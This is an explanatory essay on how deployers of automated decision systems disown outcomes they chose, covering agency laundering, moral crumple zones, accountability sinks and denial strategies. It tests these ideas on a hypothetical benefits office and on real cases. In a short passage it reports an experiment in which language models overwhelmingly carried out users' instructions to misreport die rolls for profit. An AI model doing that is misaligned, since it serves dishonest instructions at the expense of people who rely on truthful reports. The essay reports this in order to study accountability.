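# When deployers blame automated systems for decisions they intended: how to establish what the deployer wanted

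## What it means to disown an automated decision

Governments, insurers, employers and lenders use software to make or shape decisions such as who receives a benefit, which treatment a health plan covers and whose job application a recruiter reads. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies alone listed 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence in their 2025 inventory and marked 445 as high-impact. When one of these decisions harms somebody, the organisation responsible can say that the software got it wrong. Sometimes that is the whole truth, because software has defects, sellers overstate what it can do, and buyers misunderstand it. But an organisation may also choose settings that serve its own interest, get roughly the results it should have expected, and then call those results a malfunction.

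This concern dates back at least to 1979. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from an IBM presentation that year, which stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. A manager who decides in person can at least be identified. Accountability is harder to establish when a manager makes a decision, has a computer carry it out, and then blames the computer.

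### A benefits office and its threshold

In a hypothetical case, a regional office pays a disability allowance of $4,000 a year. It receives 10,000 claims annually, of which 9,000 are valid. The office is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an automated system to make or shape decisions about people. It buys a scoring program from a software company, the *vendor*. The office ought to establish whether a claimant's disability meets the legal test, but no database holds that fact. So the vendor builds the program to predict a measurable substitute, the *proxy target*, which is how closely a new claim resembles past claims that the office's inspectors stopped. The program gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, and the office refuses every claim that scores above a cut-off, the *threshold*.

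Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A *false denial* refuses the allowance to someone entitled to it, and a *false approval* grants it to someone who is not. The vendor recommends a threshold of 80, and the office runs the program at that setting for a year. Then the ministry tells the office's director to save another $5 million. A test run on the past year's claims gives her the following figures.

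| | Threshold 80 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims refused | 500 | 900 |
| Valid claims refused (false denials) | 200 | 1,100 |
| Invalid claims paid (false approvals) | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions in all | 700 | 1,200 |
| Money not paid out | $2.8 million | $8.0 million |

She lowers the threshold to 50. Eight months later, a newspaper finds that people with severe disabilities are among those refused. The office apologises and says that "the algorithm" has produced errors and that staff are working with the vendor to correct them.

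The program has failed 1,100 claimants, but it has delivered $5.2 million for the director. *Alignment to the deployer* is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves the deployer's interests, regardless of how it affects the people it makes decisions about. Lowering the threshold raised the number of wrong decisions from 700 to 1,200, but it also brought the program closer to what the director needed. A high error rate is therefore poor evidence that a system has failed its deployer.

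Whether a program is aligned to the deployer depends on which of the deployer's interests is meant. The office also has a legal duty to pay valid claims, and appeals and lawsuits may eventually cost it more than it saved, so a program that helps this year's budget may hurt the office over five years. Alignment to the deployer also concerns only the program's effects, whatever caused them. If the vendor's programmer had accidentally swapped two columns of data, the office might have saved the same $5.2 million without anyone wanting it to.

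### What the director may have had in mind

Keep the threshold of 50 and the 1,100 false denials, and the director's state of mind can still vary a good deal.

*Intent* means wanting the result, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Suppose the director reads the test run closely. At the old threshold, only 500 invalid claims were getting through, and refusing them all would save $2 million. The remaining $3 million has to come from denying people who are entitled to the allowance. She sees this, expects few of them to appeal, and sets the new threshold at 50 for that reason, so she intends the false denials as a means to the savings.

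*Knowledge* means being aware that the result will follow. Suppose the ministry has asked for no savings and the director's worry is fraud. She wants to stop as many invalid claims as she can, and she sees that a threshold of 50 will catch 900 out of 1,000 but also turn away 1,100 valid claimants. She signs anyway, although refusing them does nothing for her purpose and she would be glad to avoid it.

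*Recklessness* is consciously taking an unjustified risk. Here nobody has done a test run. An analyst warns that a threshold of 50 could affect a large number of valid claims and asks for two weeks to check. The director refuses because the financial year is about to close.

*Carelessness* is failing to look where a competent person would have looked, without any such awareness. The director is careless if they copy the figure 50 from a consultant's spreadsheet and never ask what it does.

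An office is telling the truth when it blames the software if it tested the program at 80 and left it there, but the vendor then changed the scale in an update without notice, so that 80 now catches the claims that 50 used to catch. This holds only if the office noticed and acted within a reasonable time.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that legal systems similarly classify harmful acts as intentional, reckless or negligent. These categories are harder to apply in a real office, where the analyst may have the knowledge while the director has the authority. One legal theory, systems intentionality, locates an organisation's state of mind in the systems and practices it adopts.

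### Agency laundering

Apologizing is a separate act from choosing the threshold, and it can be wrong in its own way. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term *agency laundering* for obscuring one's responsibility by having a technology or process act and letting it block demands for an account. They compare this to money laundering, in which criminals mix illicit cash with an honest business's takings to hide its source.

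Their definition rests on an account of responsibility that starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some duty in the matter, did something that is a key part of the explanation, and had the capacity to answer for it. That capacity includes access to the relevant information. On this view, being responsible means that other people may fairly ask for the person's reasons and intentions, and the person owes them an answer.

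The central example is a university department. The chair has authority over the curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies (phlogiston being the fire-substance of a long-abandoned chemical theory). She could simply cancel the courses, but she dreads the anger of the colleagues who teach them. So she hands curriculum decisions to a committee and fills it with people who she knows want the subject gone. When its defenders complain, she replies that the committee decided. Rubel, Castro and Pham draw five conditions from the case. An agent launders its agency when all of them hold:

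1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions. The chair runs the curriculum.
2. The agent makes sure that something else, whether a process, a person or an organisation, plays a causal part in that area. The chair arranges matters so that the change goes through the committee.
3. The agent credits this other thing, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability. To appoint a committee is to suggest that somebody will weigh the evidence.
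4. By delegating and vouching in this way, the agent hides how far it caused the outcome itself. The abolition looks like the committee's work.
5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible. Colleagues can ask the chair why she set up a committee, and never get to ask why she wanted the courses gone.

Eliminating phlogiston studies may well have been justified. Even so, the chair misled her colleagues about the process. She also left them no way to ask her for reasons, which Rubel et al. regard as the deeper wrong.

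In a variant called "Democratic Chair", the chair also wants to end the subject and knows the verdict in advance, because so few members of the department sympathise with the subject that any full committee would vote it down. But she delegates because she believes that departments should govern themselves. She has to account only for forming the committee, and she can do so honestly. Both chairs foresaw the result and differ only in why they delegated, which is much harder to prove than what they knew.

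### Does the deployer have to know the result?

The benefits office meets all five conditions, and it is worth checking what each one requires the director to have known.

A director can be responsible without knowing the relevant information, as long as she has access to it. She has access to test results even if she leaves them unopened in her inbox. If the vendor withheld them, she may not have had access, and she then has the best case for saying that the outcome was not hers. To delegate, she only has to install a program that will help to decide claims; she need not know how it will decide them. She vouches for the program by using the phrase "an objective assessment" in refusal letters. The chair knew how the vote would go, so her suggestion of neutrality was a ruse. But the definition requires only that the agent ascribe neutrality to the process, and a director could do so sincerely.

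Hiding one's part and failing to account for it both depend on the apology, which attributes the errors to an algorithm and omits that a person moved the threshold. A press officer who had never heard of the threshold could write the same apology, and it would affect readers the same way. So none of the five conditions requires the director to have foreseen the 1,100 false denials, let alone wanted them.

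Rubel and colleagues reach much the same view about Facebook. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system for selling advertisements offered advertisers a category called "Jew hater" and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, replied that "we never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way." Rubel and colleagues accept that this was no doubt true. They still call the case laundering, because Facebook had built the system to run with little human labour and then offered the algorithm as the thing to examine. They would reach the same verdict whether the company knew of the problem or was merely negligent. They leave open whether laundering has to be intentional, and say that inadvertent laundering seems compatible with their definition, though its moral importance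 needs more thought.

Houston's school district is a case of laundering through a proxy target. The district dismissed teachers based on EVAAS, a statistical system that scores teachers from their pupils' test results, and defended it as a reliable measure of student progress. But student progress is different from one teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on pupils' test scores. Teachers who lost their jobs were told they were ineffective, which their EVAAS scores could not show. No one could easily check a score either, because recalculating one meant recalculating all of them. The district seriously failed to account for the dismissals, but this does not show that it wanted to lose good teachers.

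Rubel and colleagues use the ride-hailing company Uber to show that the definition of laundering does not cover every unpopular use of software. Uber's app reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, which keeps them on the road for longer. A spokesperson openly described the tactic as an incentive, so Uber hid nothing. The app also tells drivers when to expect higher "surge" fares in an area. Drivers then converge there, which can make the higher fare disappear. Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues do consider this laundering, because Uber had designed the pricing and summoned the drivers.

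Laundering and intent can each occur without the other. The careless director who copied a number from a spreadsheet launders her agency if she blames the algorithm, even though she did not intend the outcome. A director would be laundering nothing if she announced in advance that she was lowering the threshold to 50 to save $5.2 million and expected 1,100 valid claimants to lose their allowance, though a court might still object to her decision. Rubel and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agency adopts a risk-scoring tool to curb arbitrary human judgments and acknowledges the tool's biases. The agency owes an account of its decision to deploy the tool, but it has not hidden that decision. An investigator who finds laundering has therefore established only that an explanation is missing. That explanation may be embarrassing incompetence, so the investigator still has to establish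 intent separately.

In practice, the condition about responsibility is probably the most open to dispute. Rubel and colleagues concede that their view of Facebook's duties will be controversial, since others see the company as a mere conduit. A vendor that supplied a program and recommended a threshold of 80 has considerably more room to dispute its responsibility than a benefits office with a statutory duty to pay valid claims.

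### Bugs, gaps, crumple zones and sinks

Four other ideas describe ways responsibility for a decision goes missing. None of them assumes that anyone wanted the outcome, and the responsibility gap almost rules out that anyone did.

The oldest of these are the four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. Two of them bear directly on the office's apology. One is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were natural hazards of programming that nobody has to answer for. The other is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Once people find a computer in the chain of causes, they tend to stop looking for the person behind it. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays an active part but intends nothing.

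Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated the list for machine learning. They write that the "bug" excuse is more plausible now than in 1996, when it may have looked like a ploy, because statistical systems err by their nature. They imagine a tumour detector with a promised accuracy of 94 percent. When it misses a tumour, its makers can say that it performed as expected, as if the margin of error were a fixed property of the machine and not something a person chose. The benefits office could likewise say that its program is 88 percent accurate and that every such program makes mistakes. Some of its mistakes were unavoidable, but the share of wrong decisions rose from 7 percent to 12 percent because someone changed a number. Cooper and colleagues allow that people may fail to step forward out of "genuine puzzlement or intentional avoidance", so the barriers can arise whether or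 not anyone is evading blame.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory can act in ways neither maker nor operator could predict, and that nobody has enough control over such actions to be justly held responsible for them. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. A deployer who wanted an outcome and arranged for the machine to produce it would normally have had the control that Matthias says is missing, so there is rarely a true responsibility gap when the deployer intended the outcome.

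Another of Matthias's examples is a reason not to apply the idea of a responsibility gap widely. A program for diagnosing lung cancer almost never misses a cancer, but in exchange it more often alarms healthy patients. Matthias thinks the programmer chose correctly, because a missed cancer is the more dangerous mistake. The programmer was choosing which people would bear the errors, and moving a threshold from 80 to 50 is the same kind of choice. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that a particular claimant would score 63, but the director could predict what would happen to claimants who did. Rubel and colleagues add that pleading a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency. For example, a manufacturer may say that its product's learning was too opaque for it to foresee an injury, which draws attention away from its own failure to test the product.

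A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system over which he or she had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, takes the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news reports concentrated on operator error. The operators had made mistakes, but they had also worked in a control room without a direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator. The plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, and its staff had instructions to test valves by a method that cut corners and saved money. The benefits office could likewise blame the caseworker who had ninety seconds to confirm each refusal. Elish writes that operators may end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally", so identifying a moral crumple zone does not by itself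 establish motive.

The term *accountability sink* comes from Dan Davies, a former banking regulator. In an interview, Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines it as an arrangement that produces a decision no identifiable person owns. Davies concluded that no modern economy could run on individuals who took every decision personally, and that people often want decisions to follow a rule rather than a person's whim, as they do when a judge decides. Some sinks are therefore necessary, but it is difficult to distinguish them from attempts to avoid responsibility.

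A passage from Davies's book, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, gives a more practical test: a sink has to stop the reactions of people affected by a decision from reaching and changing the system that made it. If refused claimants at the benefits office can reach only a call centre that cannot reopen a case or tell the director how many valid claims are failing, the office has a sink, whether or not she planned it. Caputo's related test, "responsibility scrutability", is whether outsiders can identify the official or institution responsible for a given action.

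One of Davies's examples suggests that there may be no single culprit to find. According to A Working Library's summary, nobody at Fox News seems to have explicitly decided to lie when the network broadcast false stories about Dominion's voting machines. Staff understood that audience figures came before everything else, and the false stories followed from that. A benefits office could arrive at a threshold of 50 in the same way, through a dozen meetings in which the staff all knew about the $5 million but never mentioned the valid claims.

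## Identify the excuse and find out whether it works

An investigator can check both claims in the benefits office's apology, that the refusals were errors and that the algorithm produced them. By calling the refusals errors, the office has also accepted that the claimants were entitled to the money, and it will find it hard to argue the opposite later. Most excuses contain a similar admission, so it is worth recording each explanation word for word, with its date and the name of the person who gave it, before asking for any documents.

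### Literal, interpretive and implicatory denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three ways that states respond to accusations of atrocity. In a *literal denial*, the state says that nothing happened. In an *interpretive denial*, it admits that something happened but gives it a different meaning, often through a euphemism or a legal technicality. In an *implicatory denial*, it accepts the facts and their usual meaning but resists the consequences, such as a prosecution or a change in how it works.

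Penny Crofts (2020), in *Strategies of denial and the Australian Royal Commission into Misconduct*, applied these categories to Australia's banks, which faced a public inquiry into the financial industry in 2018. She collected 132 front-page stories about the inquiry from five newspapers, 52 of which reported the banks' denials or warnings about harm to the economy. All three kinds of denial appear. AMP, a wealth manager, gave the corporate regulator false information about customers it had charged. It also claimed a legal right to charge dead people life insurance premiums, which is an interpretive denial. The Commonwealth Bank apologised, blamed executives who had since left, and treated the problem as solved, which is an implicatory denial. The benefits office's assurance that staff are already working with the vendor is also implicatory.

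Crofts's categories classify statements by their purpose, not by whether they are true. A bank that had made an honest mistake would also call it a mistake. Her sample consists of what editors chose for the front page, so it cannot show how often the banks used each kind of denial.

### Five excuses and how to test them

Deployers of automated systems tend to offer one of five explanations. The second column classifies each one by the kind of denial it involves. The classification is rough because a deployer can use the same sentence for more than one purpose.

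| Excuse | Usual kind of denial | What the deployer admits | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system made an error | Interpretive | The outcome was wrong and the system produced it | A test run or complaint that showed the outcome to someone who then left the system alone |
| The system is neutral | Literal | The system worked as designed and the results stand | Records of someone choosing the proxy target or threshold for the money it would save |
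| The system only advises and a person decides | Literal | The organisation's own staff made the decision | Reviewers who lacked the time, information or freedom to disagree |
| The vendor built it | Implicatory | The system did harm and the deployer chose to use it | Settings that the deployer changed, or warnings that the vendor passed on |
| Nobody senior knew | Interpretive | The harm happened, and junior staff may have known | A briefing or complaint summary that reached a senior person, or an order to stop sending them |

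The first two excuses contradict each other. The benefits office wrote of "an objective assessment" in its refusal letters and of "errors" in its apology. It may have innocently changed its account because it discovered a fault in the meantime. If so, the investigator can ask who discovered the fault and when.

In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that they say denied care the patients' doctors had approved. The company's excuse, according to *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), is that the tool was only a clinical guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. If so, the company cannot blame the algorithm for any wrongful refusal, because its own reviewers made the decision. The excuse is a much better defence against the charge of automating decisions than against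 the charge of refusing valid claims.

Blaming the vendor is often partly fair, so the question is how much of the fault belongs to each party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point to a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. It applies to state discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision. For the benefits office, comparing the vendor's recommended threshold of 80 with the live setting of 50 would answer much of that question.

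Even if nobody senior knew, an investigator still has to explain why. Australian criminal law mostly holds a company guilty only if someone who counts as its "directing mind" was at fault, and such a person is harder to find in a larger company. Crofts suggests that executives' ignorance may be a by-product of the company's size or something the company arranged to avoid liability. To tell which, the investigator has to find out how bad news was supposed to reach executives and whether anybody stopped it.

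### Fees for no service

Australian banks and wealth managers tried the system-error excuse on a very large scale. Their financial advisers signed clients up for an ongoing fee that often bought little more than the promise of a conversation once a year. The firms deducted the fee automatically from clients' investment accounts, including retirement savings. Over about a decade they also took it from many clients who received nothing in return, including some who had no assigned adviser and some who had died. The Financial Services Royal Commission's *Final Report* (2019) puts the compensation due at A$850 million or more. AMP alone expected to pay A$359.7 million, after receiving roughly A$1 billion in ongoing service fees over ten years.

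Andrew Thorburn, chief executive of National Australia Bank, called this "just professional negligence". He said the bank had introduced a fee it thought was right but implemented it badly. Even Wayne Byres, chair of the regulator responsible for the banks' financial soundness, said many of the cases were largely a product of poor IT and old systems. Kenneth Hayne, the commissioner, wrote, "I cannot and do not accept this." He had suggested to Thorburn that, on this account, the money had fallen into the bank's pocket by accident. Thorburn could not disagree, and said "it wasn't intended to be ours but it became ours".

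Hayne had several reasons for rejecting the story, and most of them would apply to other automated systems:

- The sums were too large, the occasions too many and the period too long for mere incompetence.
- The firms had systems that recorded incoming revenue, but none to ensure that anybody provided the service.
- In some cases a firm's own records showed that the client had no adviser or had died, so it had the information it needed to stop charging.
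- Where there was no adviser to pay, the firm kept the fee.
- Some firms checked whether they had charged dead clients only after the inquiry heard, in April 2018, that another firm had done so.

The second of these is probably the most useful to an investigator. We would expect bad software to lose track of money owed to the firm as well as services owed to the client. If a firm's controls fail only where failure costs the firm nothing, somebody probably decided which controls were worth paying for.

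The excuse of error had some basis. Hayne accepted that mistakes are inevitable in a business as large as a bank and that inadequate systems may have contributed. Many firms charged clients without asking or knowing whether an adviser had done any work, which looks more like carelessness or recklessness than intent. He therefore focused his argument about dishonesty on clients who, according to the records, could not have received any service because they had no adviser or had died.

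Under the law at the time, conduct was dishonest if ordinary people would consider it so and the person responsible knew that they would. Hayne thought a jury could find both beyond reasonable doubt. He reasoned that taking money for nothing is dishonest on its face, and that a jury could infer the knowledge unless there was some evidence that the firm believed it had a right to the money. He left any prosecution to the authorities. Crofts notes that the legal definition no longer requires the person to have known that ordinary people would consider the conduct dishonest.

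Hayne's argument is weakest where the deductions were fully automatic. He relied on an employee having directed the money to the company's own account, but perhaps nobody knew both that a particular client was dead and that the company was still charging the fee. Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (2024), calls automation "a perfect deflective foil" wherever the law requires a human to blame. Her own theory, systems intentionality, does not require finding such a person.

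The excuse seems to have worked on the corporate regulator, ASIC, for several years. ASIC announced in April 2015 that it was investigating the fees, but until early 2018 it concentrated on getting customers compensated and took no enforcement action. It apparently did not consider the criminal law until August 2018, when counsel at the inquiry asked a witness whether she had considered it. Bant says it is arguable that talk of mistakes helped steer ASIC towards claims that require no proof of a state of mind. ASIC may also have wanted to get customers their money back quickly.

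### Whether people blame a deployer less

People also shift blame onto other people, so the effect of a machine has to be measured against that of a human delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the blame* (2008) showed that a person who delegates a decision can sometimes shift responsibility for it, and that the prospect of doing so is a powerful motive to delegate. Later experiments found the same even when the delegate was effectively powerless. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes another experiment, in which Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber let people choose an agent to divide money with a stranger on their behalf. People tended to choose the agents who gave away least.

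Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether delegating to a machine shields people from blame better than delegating to a person. They recruited 149 people at a German university, and each solved ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether to base another participant's bonus on their own answers or a delegate's. One group could delegate to a human and the other to an algorithm, which the experimenters had programmed to be exactly as accurate as the people in the room. Finally, each participant could raise or cut the pay of the person who had made this choice for them by up to €4, depending on the outcome.

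| When the answer was wrong | Average reward if the person used their own work | Average reward if the person delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Group that could delegate to a human | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Group that could delegate to a machine | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Delegating to a machine was worth an extra 44 cents, while delegating to a human made no significant difference. If delegating to a machine had no real effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about four times in a hundred. After a right answer, delegating cost people nothing in either group. Yet participants did not exploit the leniency. The share who delegated was 56 percent with the machine and 46 percent with the human, which is not a significant difference. Those who doubted their own answers were the most likely to delegate.

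This is fairly weak evidence. Feier and colleagues compared ratings within each group and did not directly test whether the machine gave more protection than the human. They also say other researchers need to replicate the result. In an earlier experiment they cite, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) found no significant difference in perceived responsibility or guilt between people who shared a decision with a machine and people who shared it with another person.

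The evidence is mixed on whether blaming a system works when the system only gave advice. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, covered biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, but the reduction was about the same when a human adviser had. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a 100-point scale. When the decision-maker had followed advice to be generous, a human adviser received 37.5 points on average and an AI adviser 35.0. Observers also held people less responsible for following human advice than AI advice, but did not punish them any less. These results suggest that a deployer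 gains little by getting advice from a machine instead of a consultant.

Blaming a machine seems to help a deployer most when the decision is discriminatory. Bigman and colleagues (2020) reported that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates by age, race or gender than when a human does. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* describes the same pattern in hiring, where sexist decisions by an AI recruitment process caused less anger than those by human recruiters. The people affected by a decision may react similarly. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who got an unfavourable decision reacted less negatively if it came from AI, because they thought it fairer. If this holds outside the laboratory, a low number of complaints about an automated system is poor evidence that it treats people well.

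Using a machine could also make a deployer look worse. Before their experiment, Feier and colleagues considered that handing a serious task to an unmonitored machine might seem careless, but their participants did not punish anyone for it. Nguyen and colleagues mention a study based on publicised AI failures, in which participants saw more wrong in the AI's conduct but not in that of the organisation behind it. They also cite research finding that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard than individuals, so people may judge a company more harshly from the outset than they would a student in a laboratory.

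### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

A court cannot order a program to pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the blame people place on an AI system then returns to the deployer, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about unintended harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data, and divided the fault in percentages between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. At first, 36 percent put some of the blame on the AI. The experimenters then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

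In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user rather than the deployer. This could hurt victims in some American states, where they lose all compensation if a jury finds them even slightly at fault. However, the stories favoured this result, because the victims had done things that a juror could criticise. In the fake kidnapping, for example, the victims had posted videos from which someone could clone a voice, and had not checked whether the call was real. A juror would find much less to blame in a claimant who filled in a benefits form correctly.

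Refusal letters might still encourage the same shift. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system which gives reasons for its decisions can seem like an agent that deserves blame. It also argues that these reasons can make the people the system judges seem to have had more control than they did. The paper did not test either claim, but an investigator could check whether the benefits office's letters attribute a refusal to what the claimant did or to where the office set its threshold.

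Blaming the machine can at least provide leads. Killoran and Park suggest treating such blame as a symptom and sorting it by type. When people say they have no idea how the system works, that is evidence of a lack of transparency. When they say it would not let them do otherwise, that is evidence of a loss of human control, and if caseworkers say this, the deployer will have trouble maintaining that a person decides.

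### Whether delegation tempts people to cheat

The experiments on blame concern the people who hear an excuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) looked at the person giving the instructions. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them and instructed it by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

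| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants, and the odds of cheating were about 13 times higher for those using examples or the dial than for the rest. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved much like the participants in the first. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that lying troubles people less when they never have to spell out the lie. The figure for the dial probably overstates the dishonesty, because anyone who moved it even one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat.

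The dial resembles the benefits office case, where the ministry asked for $5 million and never mentioned refusing valid claims. An investigator who looks only for an order to refuse them may find nothing, even if everyone involved knew what the target required. In a separate check, most people correctly predicted what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, so vague instructions do not show that the person giving them did not know what would result.

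Such instructions may also protect whoever gives them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes a story in which one party tells another to make money, and the second decides on its own to hack into banks. Participants put more of the blame on the hacker, whether human or AI.

In a third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. Participants did not ask the model for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human. When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, the models overwhelmingly complied, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to comply. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a scoring program like the benefits office's cannot refuse, whereas a caseworker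 who had to turn away 1,100 valid claimants by hand might well have objected.

Delegation can make people behave worse, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors* found that it made them behave better in a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss.

### From small stakes to organisations

In the die-roll experiment, an honest participant would earn about 35 cents on average and one who always reported a six would earn 60, so the average gain from lying was at most about 25 cents. Behaviour in this task predicts some conduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, so it is reasonable evidence about individuals, including managers. It is much weaker evidence about an organisation, where one person sets the target, another chooses the threshold and a lawyer may review both.

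Neither of the two main experiments covers someone like the benefits office's director, who benefits from the errors and also has to answer for them. The participants who delegated in Feier and colleagues' study gained nothing when the machine failed, and those in Köbis and colleagues' study gained from cheating but faced no punishment. People may be far less forgiving once they learn that a mistake saved the office $5.2 million, so an investigator has good reason to establish early who gained and by how much.

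Organisations also have more chances to learn than Feier's participants, who made one delegation decision and apparently did not foresee how leniently others would judge it. An insurer handles claims every day and can see which explanations satisfy journalists and regulators. Feier and colleagues warn that others may recognise the pattern and exploit it.

In real cases, the excuse can also fail quickly. When the German airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, fares rose sharply at Lufthansa, its largest competitor on domestic routes. Lufthansa said that its automated booking system had responded to a rise in demand. The public remained furious, the Federal Cartel Office investigated, and its president said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Lufthansa's passengers could see the fare before they paid it and knew that a rival had just disappeared. The Australian banks' explanation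 may have lasted for years partly because their clients would have had to notice a single line in an investment statement.

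## Find where the deployer's interest enters the system

At the benefits office, the director's preference entered the system through one number, the threshold. Most real systems have several settings that could have the same effect, and a deployer that wants to pay out less may need to change only one. An investigator who checks the threshold, finds it reasonable and stops there could miss a preference that entered through the training data or the vendor's contract.

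| Entry point | How a preference gets in | Where to find a record of it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy target | The system predicts what a person will cost instead of what they are entitled to | Design specification, vendor's proposal |
| Training data | Someone leaves out the past cases that would make the system more generous | List of exclusions and who approved them |
| Threshold | Someone moves the cut-off so that the system refuses more claims | Configuration history, test runs at other settings |
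| Rules for overriding | Staff may refuse a claim alone but need a manager's permission to approve one | Procedure manual, log of overrides |
| Staff targets | Reviewers suffer for disagreeing with the system or for taking too long | Performance reviews, bonus plans |
| Difficulty of appeal | Deadlines, forms and page limits put off people who would win | Letter templates, budget forecasts of appeals |
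| Vendor's pay | The vendor earns more when the system refuses more | Contract, sales slides, savings reports |
| Written instructions to a language model | The wording of the question favours one answer | Full text of the instructions, with earlier drafts |

Every deployer has to make most of these choices, so finding one is not incriminating. Who made the choice and what alternatives they had seen matter more.

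### The target and the training data

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that a typical scoring system involves two programs. A "trainer" uses past cases to produce a "screener", which then scores new people. People choose the outcome to predict, the information the trainer may use and the past cases it learns from. The screener's rules follow more or less mechanically from those choices, and nobody writes them by hand. An investigator should therefore ask for what went into the trainer as well as the scoring formula.

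The outcome a deployer chooses to predict can change who succeeds. If a police force trains a program to find recruits who will make many arrests, the program will pass over people who are better at building trust with the public. In a well-known American case, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health program that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs.

Kleinberg and colleagues are especially wary of targets that are themselves human judgments, because the program copies whatever bias the judges had. The benefits office's program has this problem because it predicts how closely a claim resembles those that inspectors stopped. If the inspectors were too harsh, the program will be too. If a valid claimant is refused and never appeals, the refusal stays on file as correct, and the next version of the program learns from it. All of this can happen without anyone at the office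 wanting valid claims refused.

Someone can also skew the data on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that hires only the least productive minority applicants for a while, so that its records will make all minority applicants look like poor workers. The Consumer Federation of America (2012) made a comparable allegation about Colossus, a program that American insurers use to value injury claims. According to Computerwoche's *Consumer group*, a news story about the federation's report, insurers can leave expensive claims out of the tuning data so that the program undervalues injuries. They can also cut all payments by a fixed percentage or downgrade certain diagnoses in bulk.

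The report also found that the vendor first marketed Colossus as a way to save money and later as a way to make payments consistent. Computerwoche adds that some insurers had been uncomfortable with the original pitch. Old sales material is worth tracking down because it may state a purpose that later versions omit.

These are an advocacy group's allegations, and regulators did not accept all of them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, looked into how the insurer Allstate had tuned its payments and "found no evidence of improprieties". The Consumer Federation of America replied that the regulators had ignored evidence that Allstate, advised by the consulting firm McKinsey, deliberately cut payments to turn claims handling into a "profit center". An insurer may have an honest reason to exclude an unusually expensive claim, such as a data-entry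 error, so an investigator needs both the list of exclusions and the insurer's reasons for them.

### Deriving the threshold

A threshold implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is invalid, *F* the cost of a false denial and *A* the cost of a false approval. Denying the claim is a mistake only if the claim is valid, so the expected cost of denial is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Approving it is a mistake only if it is invalid, so the expected cost of approval is *p* × *A*. Denial is the cheaper choice when

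(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *A*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *A*).

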